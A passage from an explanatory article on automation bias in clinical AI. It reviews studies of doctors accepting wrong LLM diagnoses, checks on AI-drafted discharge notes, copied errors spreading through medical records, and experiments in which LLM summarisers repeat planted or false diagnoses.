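The pattern also appears outside pathology. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 US physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, while another 25 had only the usual sources. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, although with a prompt that the researchers had refined. A remedy that only makes clinicians more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject more correct suggestions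 too.

### Shared mistakes in simulated consultations

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured shared mistakes in another way. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers had chosen difficult cases. An assistant that used GPT-4o followed every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 consultations. At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

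After adjustment, the list included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without visible advice and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 points (plausible range 2.7 to 22.6). Neither group of doctors could look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice might be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. When doctors could see it, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When they couldn't see it, their diagnosis still matched in 19 of 47 (40%), and copying can't explain those matches. One likely reason for the overlap is that the assistant worked only from the conversation. If the doctor doesn't ask about a recent flight, for example, the assistant's input also lacks the fact that points to a clot.

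Only the gap between 57% and 40% could be due to the display. After adjustment the gap was 17 points, but the data were compatible with anything from 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more. With only thirteen doctors, the result is inconclusive and fits serious overreliance about as well as very little.

The researchers also found that visible advice lowered accuracy by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter of the cases and raised it by 43.9 points in the hardest. Advice might well distract a doctor who already has the answer, but the way the researchers sorted the cases would also produce a drop. They counted a case as easy if the doctors without advice had done well on it in the same study. Some cases will have counted as easy because those few doctors got lucky, and other doctors would do worse on them with or without AI. The same effect exaggerates the gain on hard cases.

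In a trial in real clinics, doctors probably did not copy AI text on a large scale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received a chatbot's report on the patient before the consultation. The researchers then trained software to tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without a report, and it did little better than guessing. But if a doctor adopted one wrong diagnosis in every fifty notes, comparing whole groups of notes would probably not reveal it.

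### Experience and time pressure

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice. In an older experiment that Sánchez reviews, radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. The table shows how often they gave the correct reading.

| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

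When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they were wrong more than half the time. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would miss this difference. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have read the same images alone, so some of the errors may not be due to the AI's suggestions.

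Guo and colleagues found that junior pathologists gained 12.5 points from using the AI, while senior pathologists gained 4.4. So the people who benefit most from its advice are probably also the least able to notice when it is wrong. A hospital could address this by giving the software only to senior staff, but it would lose most of the benefit.

Rosbach and colleagues had their experts estimate half of the images under time pressure, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight on those images. They didn't change from right to wrong more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth than without time pressure. Experts who had more professional experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely less on the AI.

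Doctors may also become worse at catching errors as they use AI. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors had worked with software that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the software, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the decline is real, it is a problem for any hospital that relies on its doctors to review AI output for years to come.

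### Drafted notes

A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis still has to make a decision. A drafted note needs only a signature. To find out how well doctors check drafts, researchers have to count the errors in the unedited draft and then see how many remain in the signed version:

Catch rate = errors removed by the clinician ÷ errors in the draft

In a paediatric emergency department trial, researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either a standard discharge document assembled from templates or one drafted by an LLM (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*). They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with LLM drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing.

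The drafts contained 22 additions that nothing in the chart supported, and clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). The drafts also contained 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations, and clinicians caught 6 of those (27%). The exact percentages are uncertain with such small numbers, but chance would not easily explain a gap this large.

The reason may be that a clinician who has just examined a child remembers that the child had no rash, so an invented rash stands out. A wrong expansion replaces an abbreviation that is in the chart, and it may be an ordinary medical term. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and neither would look odd in a list of past illnesses. The clinician would have to remember which one applies or look it up.

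Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. Only 58 of these records were LLM-drafted, so the true rate of such discrepancies in LLM-drafted records could still be as high as about 5%. Many children who go home from an emergency department also have short medical histories, and the same mistake could do more harm in the record of an older patient with several diseases. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well.

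The trial also shows why a count of edits is a poor measure of safety. Clinicians changed 83% of the drafts, but 16 of the 22 wrong expansions survived. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* analysed changes to notes drafted by AI scribes. Clinicians often corrected apparent factual errors, and they replaced definite statements about diagnoses and causes with more cautious ones. So doctors catch some overcalls (possible diagnoses written down without support from the findings), but the study can't measure how many they miss, because a list of edits includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

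Results are more encouraging for older speech recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are often easy to spot because a misheard word tends to make the sentence nonsensical, whereas a sentence containing an LLM's error usually still makes sense. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to find.

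### Less editing, more errors

In a pilot covering 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, an LLM drafted summaries of hospital stays. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that residents, the doctors in training who normally write these summaries, edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of those written by physicians. Their supervising attending physicians then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts, but also rated those summaries as more complete.

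William Small, who led the study, sees a risk of automation bias here, which is plausible, but the same pattern could arise without it. Suppose residents catch half of the errors in any draft. If the AI drafts contain twice as many errors, the reviewed versions will too, even though the residents checked them just as carefully. Residents may also have edited the AI drafts less partly because their style was better. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the share of errors residents caught.

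Editing can also remove useful information. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a South Korean study by Song, Park and colleagues, compared notes that six emergency physicians wrote by hand, unedited LLM drafts, and drafts that the physicians had edited. JUCM reports that, on a five-point scale, the edited notes scored 4.23 for completeness, higher than the handwritten notes (4.03) but lower than the unedited drafts (4.34). The edited notes also scored higher than the handwritten notes for correctness (4.38 against 4.20).

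The Korean physicians took 69.5 seconds to write a note without a draft and 32 seconds with one. Half a minute is enough to read a short note and fix its wording, but hardly enough to check each statement against the chart. Thorough review might use up the time that the draft saves. In a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, some eye doctors edited LLM drafts while others wrote from scratch. Those who edited drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and took longer on referrals.

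Doctors' own summaries are not a high standard either. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays. Doctors who didn't know the source of each summary approved 92% of the AI ones with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. Approval depends on the reader's judgment, though, so doctors can miss a plausible error in this test just as they can in an ordinary review.

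Better models will produce fewer errors, but the number that reach the record may fall more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 80% of them. Then 2% of signed notes contain one. If a new model makes serious errors in only 2% of drafts, but doctors come to trust it and catch only 30% of them, 1.4% of signed notes will contain one. Errors in signed notes will have fallen by less than a third, despite a fivefold drop in draft errors.

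### Training, explanations and a diagnosis of one's own

Training, the most obvious remedy, didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan. They had spent 20 hours on it, including lessons in evaluating AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

A course on automation bias would also be limited because it wouldn't teach pathologists to recognise tumours they miss on their own. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. This fits the 81 lung readings in which the pathologist was wrong both with and without the AI.

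Another idea is to have the software explain its answer so that the doctor can check the reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

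| Format of the AI's answer | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The high figure for the list is worrying because clinicians usually get a ranked list when they ask an LLM for a differential. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step arguments help physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their data only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step argument as with hardly any explanation. GPT-4 also gave better answers when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right.

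When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, radiologists with the list scored 95.8% and those with the argument 94.0%. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from better advice rather than better checking. The last column also has a weakness, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, on about four to seven cases per format, and some may have been more convincing than others. A radiologist working alone might also have made some of the same mistakes.

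In the list group, radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis 63% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80% of the time when the explanation was also wrong. If they had checked the explanations closely, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was wrong. A wrong explanation that supports a wrong diagnosis may be more convincing than a correct one that fits it badly.

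Doctors could also form their own diagnosis before they look at the AI's. Sánchez recommends this, along with treating the AI's answer as one piece of evidence and investigating any disagreement. Diagnosing first should reduce anchoring, because the doctor's first idea doesn't come from the software. It also makes disagreements visible. If a doctor has written "blood clot" and then reads "pneumonia", they have a reason to go back to the patient. They might never have thought of a clot if they had read the AI's answer first.

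Sánchez presents this as an untested proposal. Rosbach's experiment isn't a fair test of it. The AI strongly influenced pathologists who had already made their own estimates, but they had made them two weeks earlier and most had probably forgotten them. A written first diagnosis would also let a hospital count how often its doctors change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. However, the method takes extra time, and it can't help when the doctor and the software lack the same fact.

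To make drafted notes faster to check, NYU Langone has linked each fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can open the source instead of searching through the chart. The links should help most with inventions and wrong expansions, if the doctor clicks on them. They are less useful for omissions, because a fact that the summary leaves out has no link. NYU Langone plans a randomised trial of how the tool affects the quality of notes and the time they take.

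### A traffic light for AI advice

All these remedies leave the doctor to decide which answers to check more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help with that decision in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the others also saw two cues about how far to trust them.

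The first cue was ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a coloured signal. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains the method. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. With an invented usual accuracy of 90%, it would work like this:

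| Ratings from the three models | Average | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 98%, 95%, 92% | 95% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 73% | 91% | Orange |
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This gain can't be compared directly with the 14-point loss from planted errors in the earlier trial in Pakistan, because the model and the comparison groups were different. The later trial tested both cues together, so the reminder about average accuracy may account for some of the gain.

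The method depends on the three models making different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail on the same cases, all three will miss 20%, and the second and third models add nothing. The real figure is probably in between, since LLMs learn from much of the same text. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, is also the model that gives the advice.

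This matters more in practice than in the trial. The researchers deliberately put the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating statements it might never have produced. In a hospital, it would be rating its own mistakes and may well score them as correct. The trial could therefore overstate how often the signal correctly turns red.

The average can also hide a useful warning. In the third row of the table, one model is highly uncertain, but the other two are certain, so the signal stays orange. If most answers get an orange signal, doctors may soon start ignoring it. A red signal on a correct answer could also lead a doctor to reject that answer. Rejecting good advice was the more common problem among the lung pathologists.

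The rating would be least helpful for a patient like the man with the blood clot in the first section. All three models would read the same emergency note, which doesn't mention his long flight, and could reasonably give pneumonia a high rating. The physician would then see an orange or even a green light next to the wrong diagnosis, and would have less reason to ask the patient about the past week than if there were no light.

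## How does an accepted error spread through the record?

Once a clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis and signs the note, later readers take it for that clinician's own finding. They usually can't see that software suggested it, and they pass it on in the same ways clinicians passed on errors before AI.

*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes one of those older errors. A 78-year-old man came to an emergency department with chest pain, and his record listed a history of "PE". The physician read this as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and ordered a CT scan to look for another one. When he went to explain the scan, the patient said he had never had a clot or taken blood thinners. The physician searched the older notes and found the first "PE" nearly ten years back, where it clearly meant "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted the letters under "past medical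 history" by mistake, and other clinicians then copied them for years, until they also appeared on the problem list.

The patient was not harmed, and the physician added a line to the record stating that the patient had never had a pulmonary embolism. Hirschtick doubts that this fixed the problem. The record still contained many notes listing the clot and only one correcting it, so the next doctor could easily copy the error again.

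### Copied notes

Clinicians routinely reuse text from an earlier note in a new one, a practice called copy-forward. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Copy and Paste ETTO* (2017) cites a survey in which 90% of physicians who wrote hospital notes electronically used copy and paste for their daily notes. Of those, 81% frequently copied from other physicians and 72% copied from earlier admissions.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured how much repeated text this produces. They searched 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine in Pennsylvania wrote about nearly two million patients between 2015 and 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. The share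 rose from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes, before hospitals began using LLMs to draft notes.

Nearly half of the duplicated text (45.9%) came from a different author. A doctor who copies "possible pneumonia" from a colleague's note has only the note to go on, while the colleague might remember why they wrote it. Some of these matches may come from shared templates. But the method misses rephrased text, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher. The figures come from a single health system.

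*CARE* (2026), which tests software for finding omissions in AI summaries, reports a lower figure. In its 500 hospital admissions, 19.9% of sentences repeated something from earlier in the same stay. A lower figure is expected, since a single stay contains less to copy than years of notes. Still, 484 of the 500 admissions contained at least one repeat.

Most copied text is presumably true. Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a sensible response to software that requires a new document for every visit, because old facts are easily missed unless someone carries them forward. They estimate that a physician with ten patients a day would otherwise have about 85 pages to read. But copying also multiplies errors, and correcting one copy leaves the others in place.

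A copied note can also hide the fact that a planned treatment was never given. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman with ovarian cancer who had once had a clot in her lung. The intern who admitted her wrote that she would receive heparin to prevent another, but nobody ordered it. The next day a different team took over, and its intern copied the plan. The same note reappeared on four consecutive days, and each time two doctors senior to the intern signed it. She went home without receiving any heparin and returned two days later with a pulmonary embolism. Heparin doesn't prevent every clot, so she might have had this one anyway, but each day's note had made it look as if she was getting the drug.

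MacDonald, in *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, describes a case with a worse outcome. On a patient's ninth day in hospital, a nurse wrote that the patient could not move either leg and that the team knew. The repeat MRI scan did not take place until day 13, when it showed a large bleed pressing on the spinal cord in the neck. Six months later the patient was still almost completely paralysed below that point. MacDonald links this and other cases to misuse of copied and automatically inserted text.

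These individual cases can't show how often copying harms patients. ECRI looked for research on this and found few studies, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

### How the doubt gets lost

Copying keeps the original words, but clinicians shorten them in problem lists, handovers and letters. Suppose an emergency physician writes "Breathless, fever. Probably pneumonia. X-ray unclear, clot not excluded." Only "pneumonia" reaches the problem list and the next doctors. When the patient recovers slowly, his family doctor refers him to a lung specialist for "breathlessness after pneumonia". The specialist has no particular reason to question the hospital's diagnosis and writes back about "your patient with recent pneumonia". The family doctor now has letters from two hospital doctors who seem to agree, although both letters are based on the emergency physician's guess.

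Each writer had a good reason to be brief, but the specialist never learned that the physician was unsure or what the diagnosis was based on. The referral letter would have looked the same whether the diagnosis came from a clear X-ray, a blood culture or the first entry in an LLM's differential.

Researchers would have to follow the same diagnosis through several clinicians' notes, and record how sure each clinician was, to measure whether diagnoses harden in this way. No published study seems to have done this. The closest evidence covers a single step, from the triage nurse to the emergency physician.

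*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) analysed 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a clot in the lung. In 4.1% of visits, the nurse mentioned heart failure in the reason for the visit, for example by typing "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). The table shows the results, adjusted for differences between the patients.

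| | Heart failure mentioned | Heart failure not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

All of these patients had heart failure, whether or not the nurse mentioned it, and clots were about equally common in both groups. But physicians who had read the words "heart failure" tested for a clot about a third less often. They found roughly one in 15 of the clots that were discovered within 30 days, while the other physicians found one in five.

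The difference in testing is well supported, but the difference in missed clots is based on very few patients. Heart failure appeared in the reason for about 4,400 visits, and before adjustment 0.05% of those led to a diagnosis of a clot in the emergency department, which is about two people. Ly and colleagues also note that the physician may have followed the patient rather than the nurse's entry, since a patient who tells the nurse that his heart failure is getting worse will probably tell the physician too.

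### When "possible" becomes a code

Doctors can leave out a doubt by accident, but US coding rules sometimes require its removal. If a doctor still calls a diagnosis "possible", "suspected" or "still to be ruled out" when a patient leaves hospital, CDC's *ICD-10-CM Guidelines* (2026) require coders to code it as if the patient had the disease. For outpatients, coders must use the symptom or abnormal result instead. "Possible pulmonary embolism" therefore becomes pulmonary embolism after a hospital stay and, for instance, shortness of breath after a clinic visit.

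Under the hospital rule, a suspected clot gets the same code as a confirmed one because both need much the same tests and early treatment. The code therefore gives a fair picture of the care, but anyone who later sees only the code can't tell whether the clot was confirmed.

Much of the software that sends reminders or searches for patients works from codes, which is probably why the London man without diabetes was invited to eye screening. A nurse or doctor who sees such an invitation or reminder may then wrongly assume that someone has confirmed the disease.

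The coding rule makes it easy for an overcall to become a recorded diagnosis. If an LLM adds "possible heart failure" to a draft discharge summary and the doctor leaves it in, the coder may record heart failure even though no doctor believed the patient had it. As a safeguard, an additional diagnosis can be coded only if it affected the patient's care, for example by requiring tests, treatment or a longer stay. A stray phrase should fail this requirement, but it may pass if a doctor ordered a heart scan because of it.

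### A missed clot and four clinicians

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on whether each clinician thinks afresh. Suppose that the LLM in the first section had left pulmonary embolism off its differential for the breathless man altogether. Four clinicians then have a chance to notice. The error survives only if all four miss it:

Chance of survival = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃) × (1 − c₄)

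Here c₁ is the chance that the first clinician catches the error, c₂ is the chance that the second catches it if the first missed it, and so on. The table compares four clinicians who judge independently with four who increasingly trust the clinicians before them. All the numbers are invented.

| Clinician | Independent: catches it | Still wrong | Trusting: catches it | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
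| Emergency physician | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ward doctor | 50% | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| Doctor who discharges him | 50% | 13% | 10% | 34% |
| Family doctor | 50% | 6% | 10% | 30% |

The error survives in 6% of cases with independent checks and in 30% with trusting ones. It would take another fifteen trusting clinicians, each with a 10% chance of catching the error, to bring 30% down to 6%. If only the family doctor took a fresh look, and caught half of the errors instead of a tenth, the error would survive in 17% of cases. That figure would be the same if the discharging doctor took the fresh look instead, but the patient would get the right treatment sooner.

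The independent calculation can also be wrong when clinicians all lack the same fact, even if none of them defers to another. Suppose that half of all such patients have an obvious clue, such as a swollen leg, and each clinician catches the error in 90% of them. The other half have no clue in their notes, and each clinician catches the error in only 10%. The average is still 50%, but the error survives all four clinicians in 33% of cases, nearly all of them in the second half. So if a hospital found that many errors survived four clinicians, it could not conclude that its staff trusted one another too much.

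Different checks could have stopped the error at different steps. The emergency physician could have asked about recent travel, surgery and leg pain. CRICO's *What Else Could This Be?*, from the insurer that covers Harvard's hospitals, also suggests a prompt in the record software to consider a clot when a patient has a fast pulse and a borderline oxygen level. Such a prompt uses measurements, so it would appear even if the LLM and the triage nurse had both pointed to an infection.

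The ward doctor could have learned from the X-ray report or the handover that nobody had looked for a clot. CRICO suggests that the radiologist add a comment to the report saying that an X-ray is a poor way to look for a clot and that a doctor worried about one should order a CT scan. A line in the handover such as "not tested for a clot" would also work.

The doctor who discharges the patient needs to know the reasons for the diagnosis. CRICO's *Narrow focus fogs opportunity for timely PE diagnosis* discusses a real case in which the clinicians never considered pulmonary embolism or ordered a D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule out clots. CRICO recommends asking "What else could it be?" and writing down the reasoning. If the notes gave a shadow on the X-ray as the reason for "pneumonia", the doctor could check whether the final X-ray report confirmed the shadow, which they couldn't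 do if the notes gave only the diagnosis.

A repeat visit for the same complaint would give the family doctor one clue that the others lacked, because CRICO treats such visits as a reason to reconsider the diagnosis. But the man may die before he makes one.

### Planted diagnoses in 300 hospital records

LLMs increasingly summarise notes for later clinicians. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested whether such a model passes on an overcall. In one example, a doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, and mentions it only because the patient has asked about it many times. An AI model may take this as a sign that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence.

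The researchers took the records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates LLMs. They chose diagnoses that seemed to appear nowhere in the patient's codes or notes. They called a diagnosis "related" if it occurred in at least 10% of patients with the same main illness and at least twice as often as usual, and "unrelated" if it occurred in fewer than 2% of those patients and less than half as often as usual.

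An LLM called Qwen3.8-27B then wrote two versions of a passage from one of the notes. The first rephrased the passage without changing its meaning, and the second mentioned the chosen diagnosis as possible, suspected or not ruled out. The two resulting records were otherwise identical. Another LLM read each record and wrote the account of the hospital stay for the discharge summary. If the diagnosis appeared only in the second summary, it was almost certainly there because of the added mention.

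Six models read the records. The main one, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, repeated 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones.

| Model that wrote the summary | Related diagnoses repeated | Unrelated diagnoses repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main) | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% |
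| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% |

The gap between related and unrelated diagnoses could be due to chance in the main model. The differences between models are larger. The two models whose summaries of the original records were rated most accurate repeated the most planted diagnoses, and the model rated least accurate repeated the fewest. A thorough summary includes more of what is in the notes, including mistakes, so a model may repeat few planted diagnoses just because it leaves a lot out.

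The wording of the planted text may matter too. When Nemotron wrote the overcalls instead of Qwen, the main model repeated only 10.2% and 8.3% of them. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while Qwen added 16. For additions of 7 to 12 words, the rates were almost the same (13.5% and 14.3%). A longer mention is therefore probably more likely to reach the summary, though these comparisons involve few cases.

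The models nearly always kept the notes' uncertainty about the planted diagnoses, and none turned more than 0.6% of these diagnoses into confirmed ones. They had been instructed to write only from the notes and to hedge wherever the notes did. A faithful summary of a record that contains an error will often include the error. The error then reaches more readers, because many more people read a discharge summary than one line in an old nursing note. One of them is the coder, who may have to record a "possible" diagnosis as if it were established.

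Software without such instructions might lose the doubt more often. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for whether models preserve uncertainty in clinical text, includes a prompt for handover summaries with a similar rule against making hedged statements definite. Neither that prompt nor the one Liu and colleagues used requires the model to include who made a statement or what it was based on. A summary can therefore keep the word "possible" but leave the next doctor unable to find out who thought so or why.

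### Why the quality scores didn't change

Liu and colleagues also tested whether common quality measures would reveal the planted diagnoses. They compared each summary with the one the patient's doctor had written, and had an LLM rate the generated summary's accuracy, coverage and overall usefulness. Of 70 comparisons between summaries with and without a planted diagnosis in the record, only two showed a detectable difference, both small. Chance alone would produce three or four. One wrong phrase barely affects the average score of a long summary, so a hospital that relied on such scores would not notice the problem.

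A clinician on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which record contained the planted diagnosis. The clinician and the software agreed in 22 pairs on whether the summary had repeated the planted diagnosis. However, the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be genuine overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable given the record. The researchers had searched for each disease by its official title and a list of synonyms, so they could miss one that a doctor had recorded under another name. Some of the repeated diagnoses in the table were therefore not errors.

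Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reached the summary, and the clinician thought that five of these would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers deliberately picked pairs so that the software had found a repeated diagnosis in half of them, so seven out of 14 doesn't show how often overcalls reach the summary. The five out of seven is more informative, although it is one person's judgment of seven summaries, and it suggests that the word "possible" doesn't make an overcall harmless.

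The results may not apply to hospitals for other reasons too. The AI text was artificial, and about 95% of the planted diagnoses used the official disease title word for word, which doctors seldom do. Because of privacy rules, the researchers ran every model on their own computers, so they tested open-weight models (which anyone can download) and none of the leading commercial ones. A stronger model might flag an unsupported diagnosis, or it might repeat it more reliably, as the two best Gemma models did. The experiment also covered only one round of summarising. In a hospital, the summary would join the record, and another model might summarise that record a week later.

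### Summaries that repeat summaries

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that AI text can affect later summaries even without a planted error. They added AI summaries of earlier notes to the same records until the summaries made up 5% to 50% of the text. For comparison, they added the same amount of copied human text or standard filler. A model again wrote the account of the hospital stay.

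The results were slightly worse with the AI summaries. When added text made up half of the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with random copied passages, and 0.43 points lower than with filler. These differences were about half as large as the normal variation between two summaries by the same model. But the final text was also less similar to the doctor's version for all seven models in this experiment, including Qwen, which was reading notes it had written.

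The AI summaries seemed to affect the scores through the facts they selected. Their style was not the cause, because the scores hardly changed when Qwen reworded the copied human notes and kept their content. With the AI summaries in the record, the main model wrote longer accounts with more statements that the doctor's version didn't contain, but the share of statements that contradicted it changed little. One explanation is that the model gave repeated facts more weight. Some of the extra statements may have been true and even useful, since the doctor's summary doesn't list every fact.

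If this explanation is right, an error that an early AI summary includes is more likely to appear in the next one. The same problem arose with human readers in the case of the man with "PE" in his history. They saw the diagnosis in many notes and had no sign that all of them traced back to a single note.

### False advice in real discharge notes

The models in Liu's experiments had no instruction to question the notes. A study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, asked models to do exactly that. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. The researchers also collected 140 health myths from public forums and social media, and wrote a set of invented cases. They then asked 20 LLMs to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information.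 (A press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the number of models as nine, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20.)

When given a neutral prompt, the models accepted nearly half of the false recommendations in the discharge notes, but far fewer of the social media myths. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical advice. A model that is summarising a note rather than checking it for mistakes might well accept more of them.

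Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes in the press release that AI systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default". The difference in results between notes and social media is weak evidence for this, because they contained different claims. A model may reject a myth about putting garlic in the rectum because it is absurd, and accept advice to avoid citrus fruit before a blood test because it sounds reasonable. A fair test would present the same claim in a note and in a social media post.

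Changing the prompt gives better evidence, since the claim stays the same. Models accepted false claims more often when the prompt appealed to an authority than when its wording was neutral. An appeal to popularity reduced acceptance across all the material from almost a third to about an eighth. The effect of authority is relevant to medical records, where nearly every statement comes with the authority of a doctor or nurse.

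Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of them on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. The overall figures may therefore be too pessimistic for the leading models of late 2026. The trend had exceptions, and the hardest model to mislead was medium-sized.

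Simple warnings can also help. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes an earlier study in which researchers put one made-up disease, symptom or test into each fictional patient's case. The models often repeated the made-up detail and added confident explanations, but did so much less when the prompt included a one-line warning.

But these tests used claims that a well-informed reader could recognise as false, such as that cold milk treats bleeding or that a made-up disease is real. A false "history of pulmonary embolism" in a 78-year-old man is medically plausible, so a model can't reject it from general knowledge, however large the model is or whatever warning it receives. The emergency physician found the error because he told the patient why he wanted the scan, and then read back through nearly ten years of notes.

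## Can wrong predictions spoil the data used to train and check later models?

Hospitals retrain predictive models on recent records because patients, treatments and coding habits change. They use the same records to check whether a model still works. But once a model is in use, it affects what goes into those records.

Predictions can distort the data used to train and check later models in three ways. A prediction may change a patient's treatment, and therefore the outcome that staff record. A clinician may accept a wrong AI diagnosis, which then becomes a label. A model that changes how staff care for patients also changes the data fed to other models. These distortions begin with the software, unlike label leakage, which comes from clinicians' own suspicions.

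### When a useful alert looks like a false alarm

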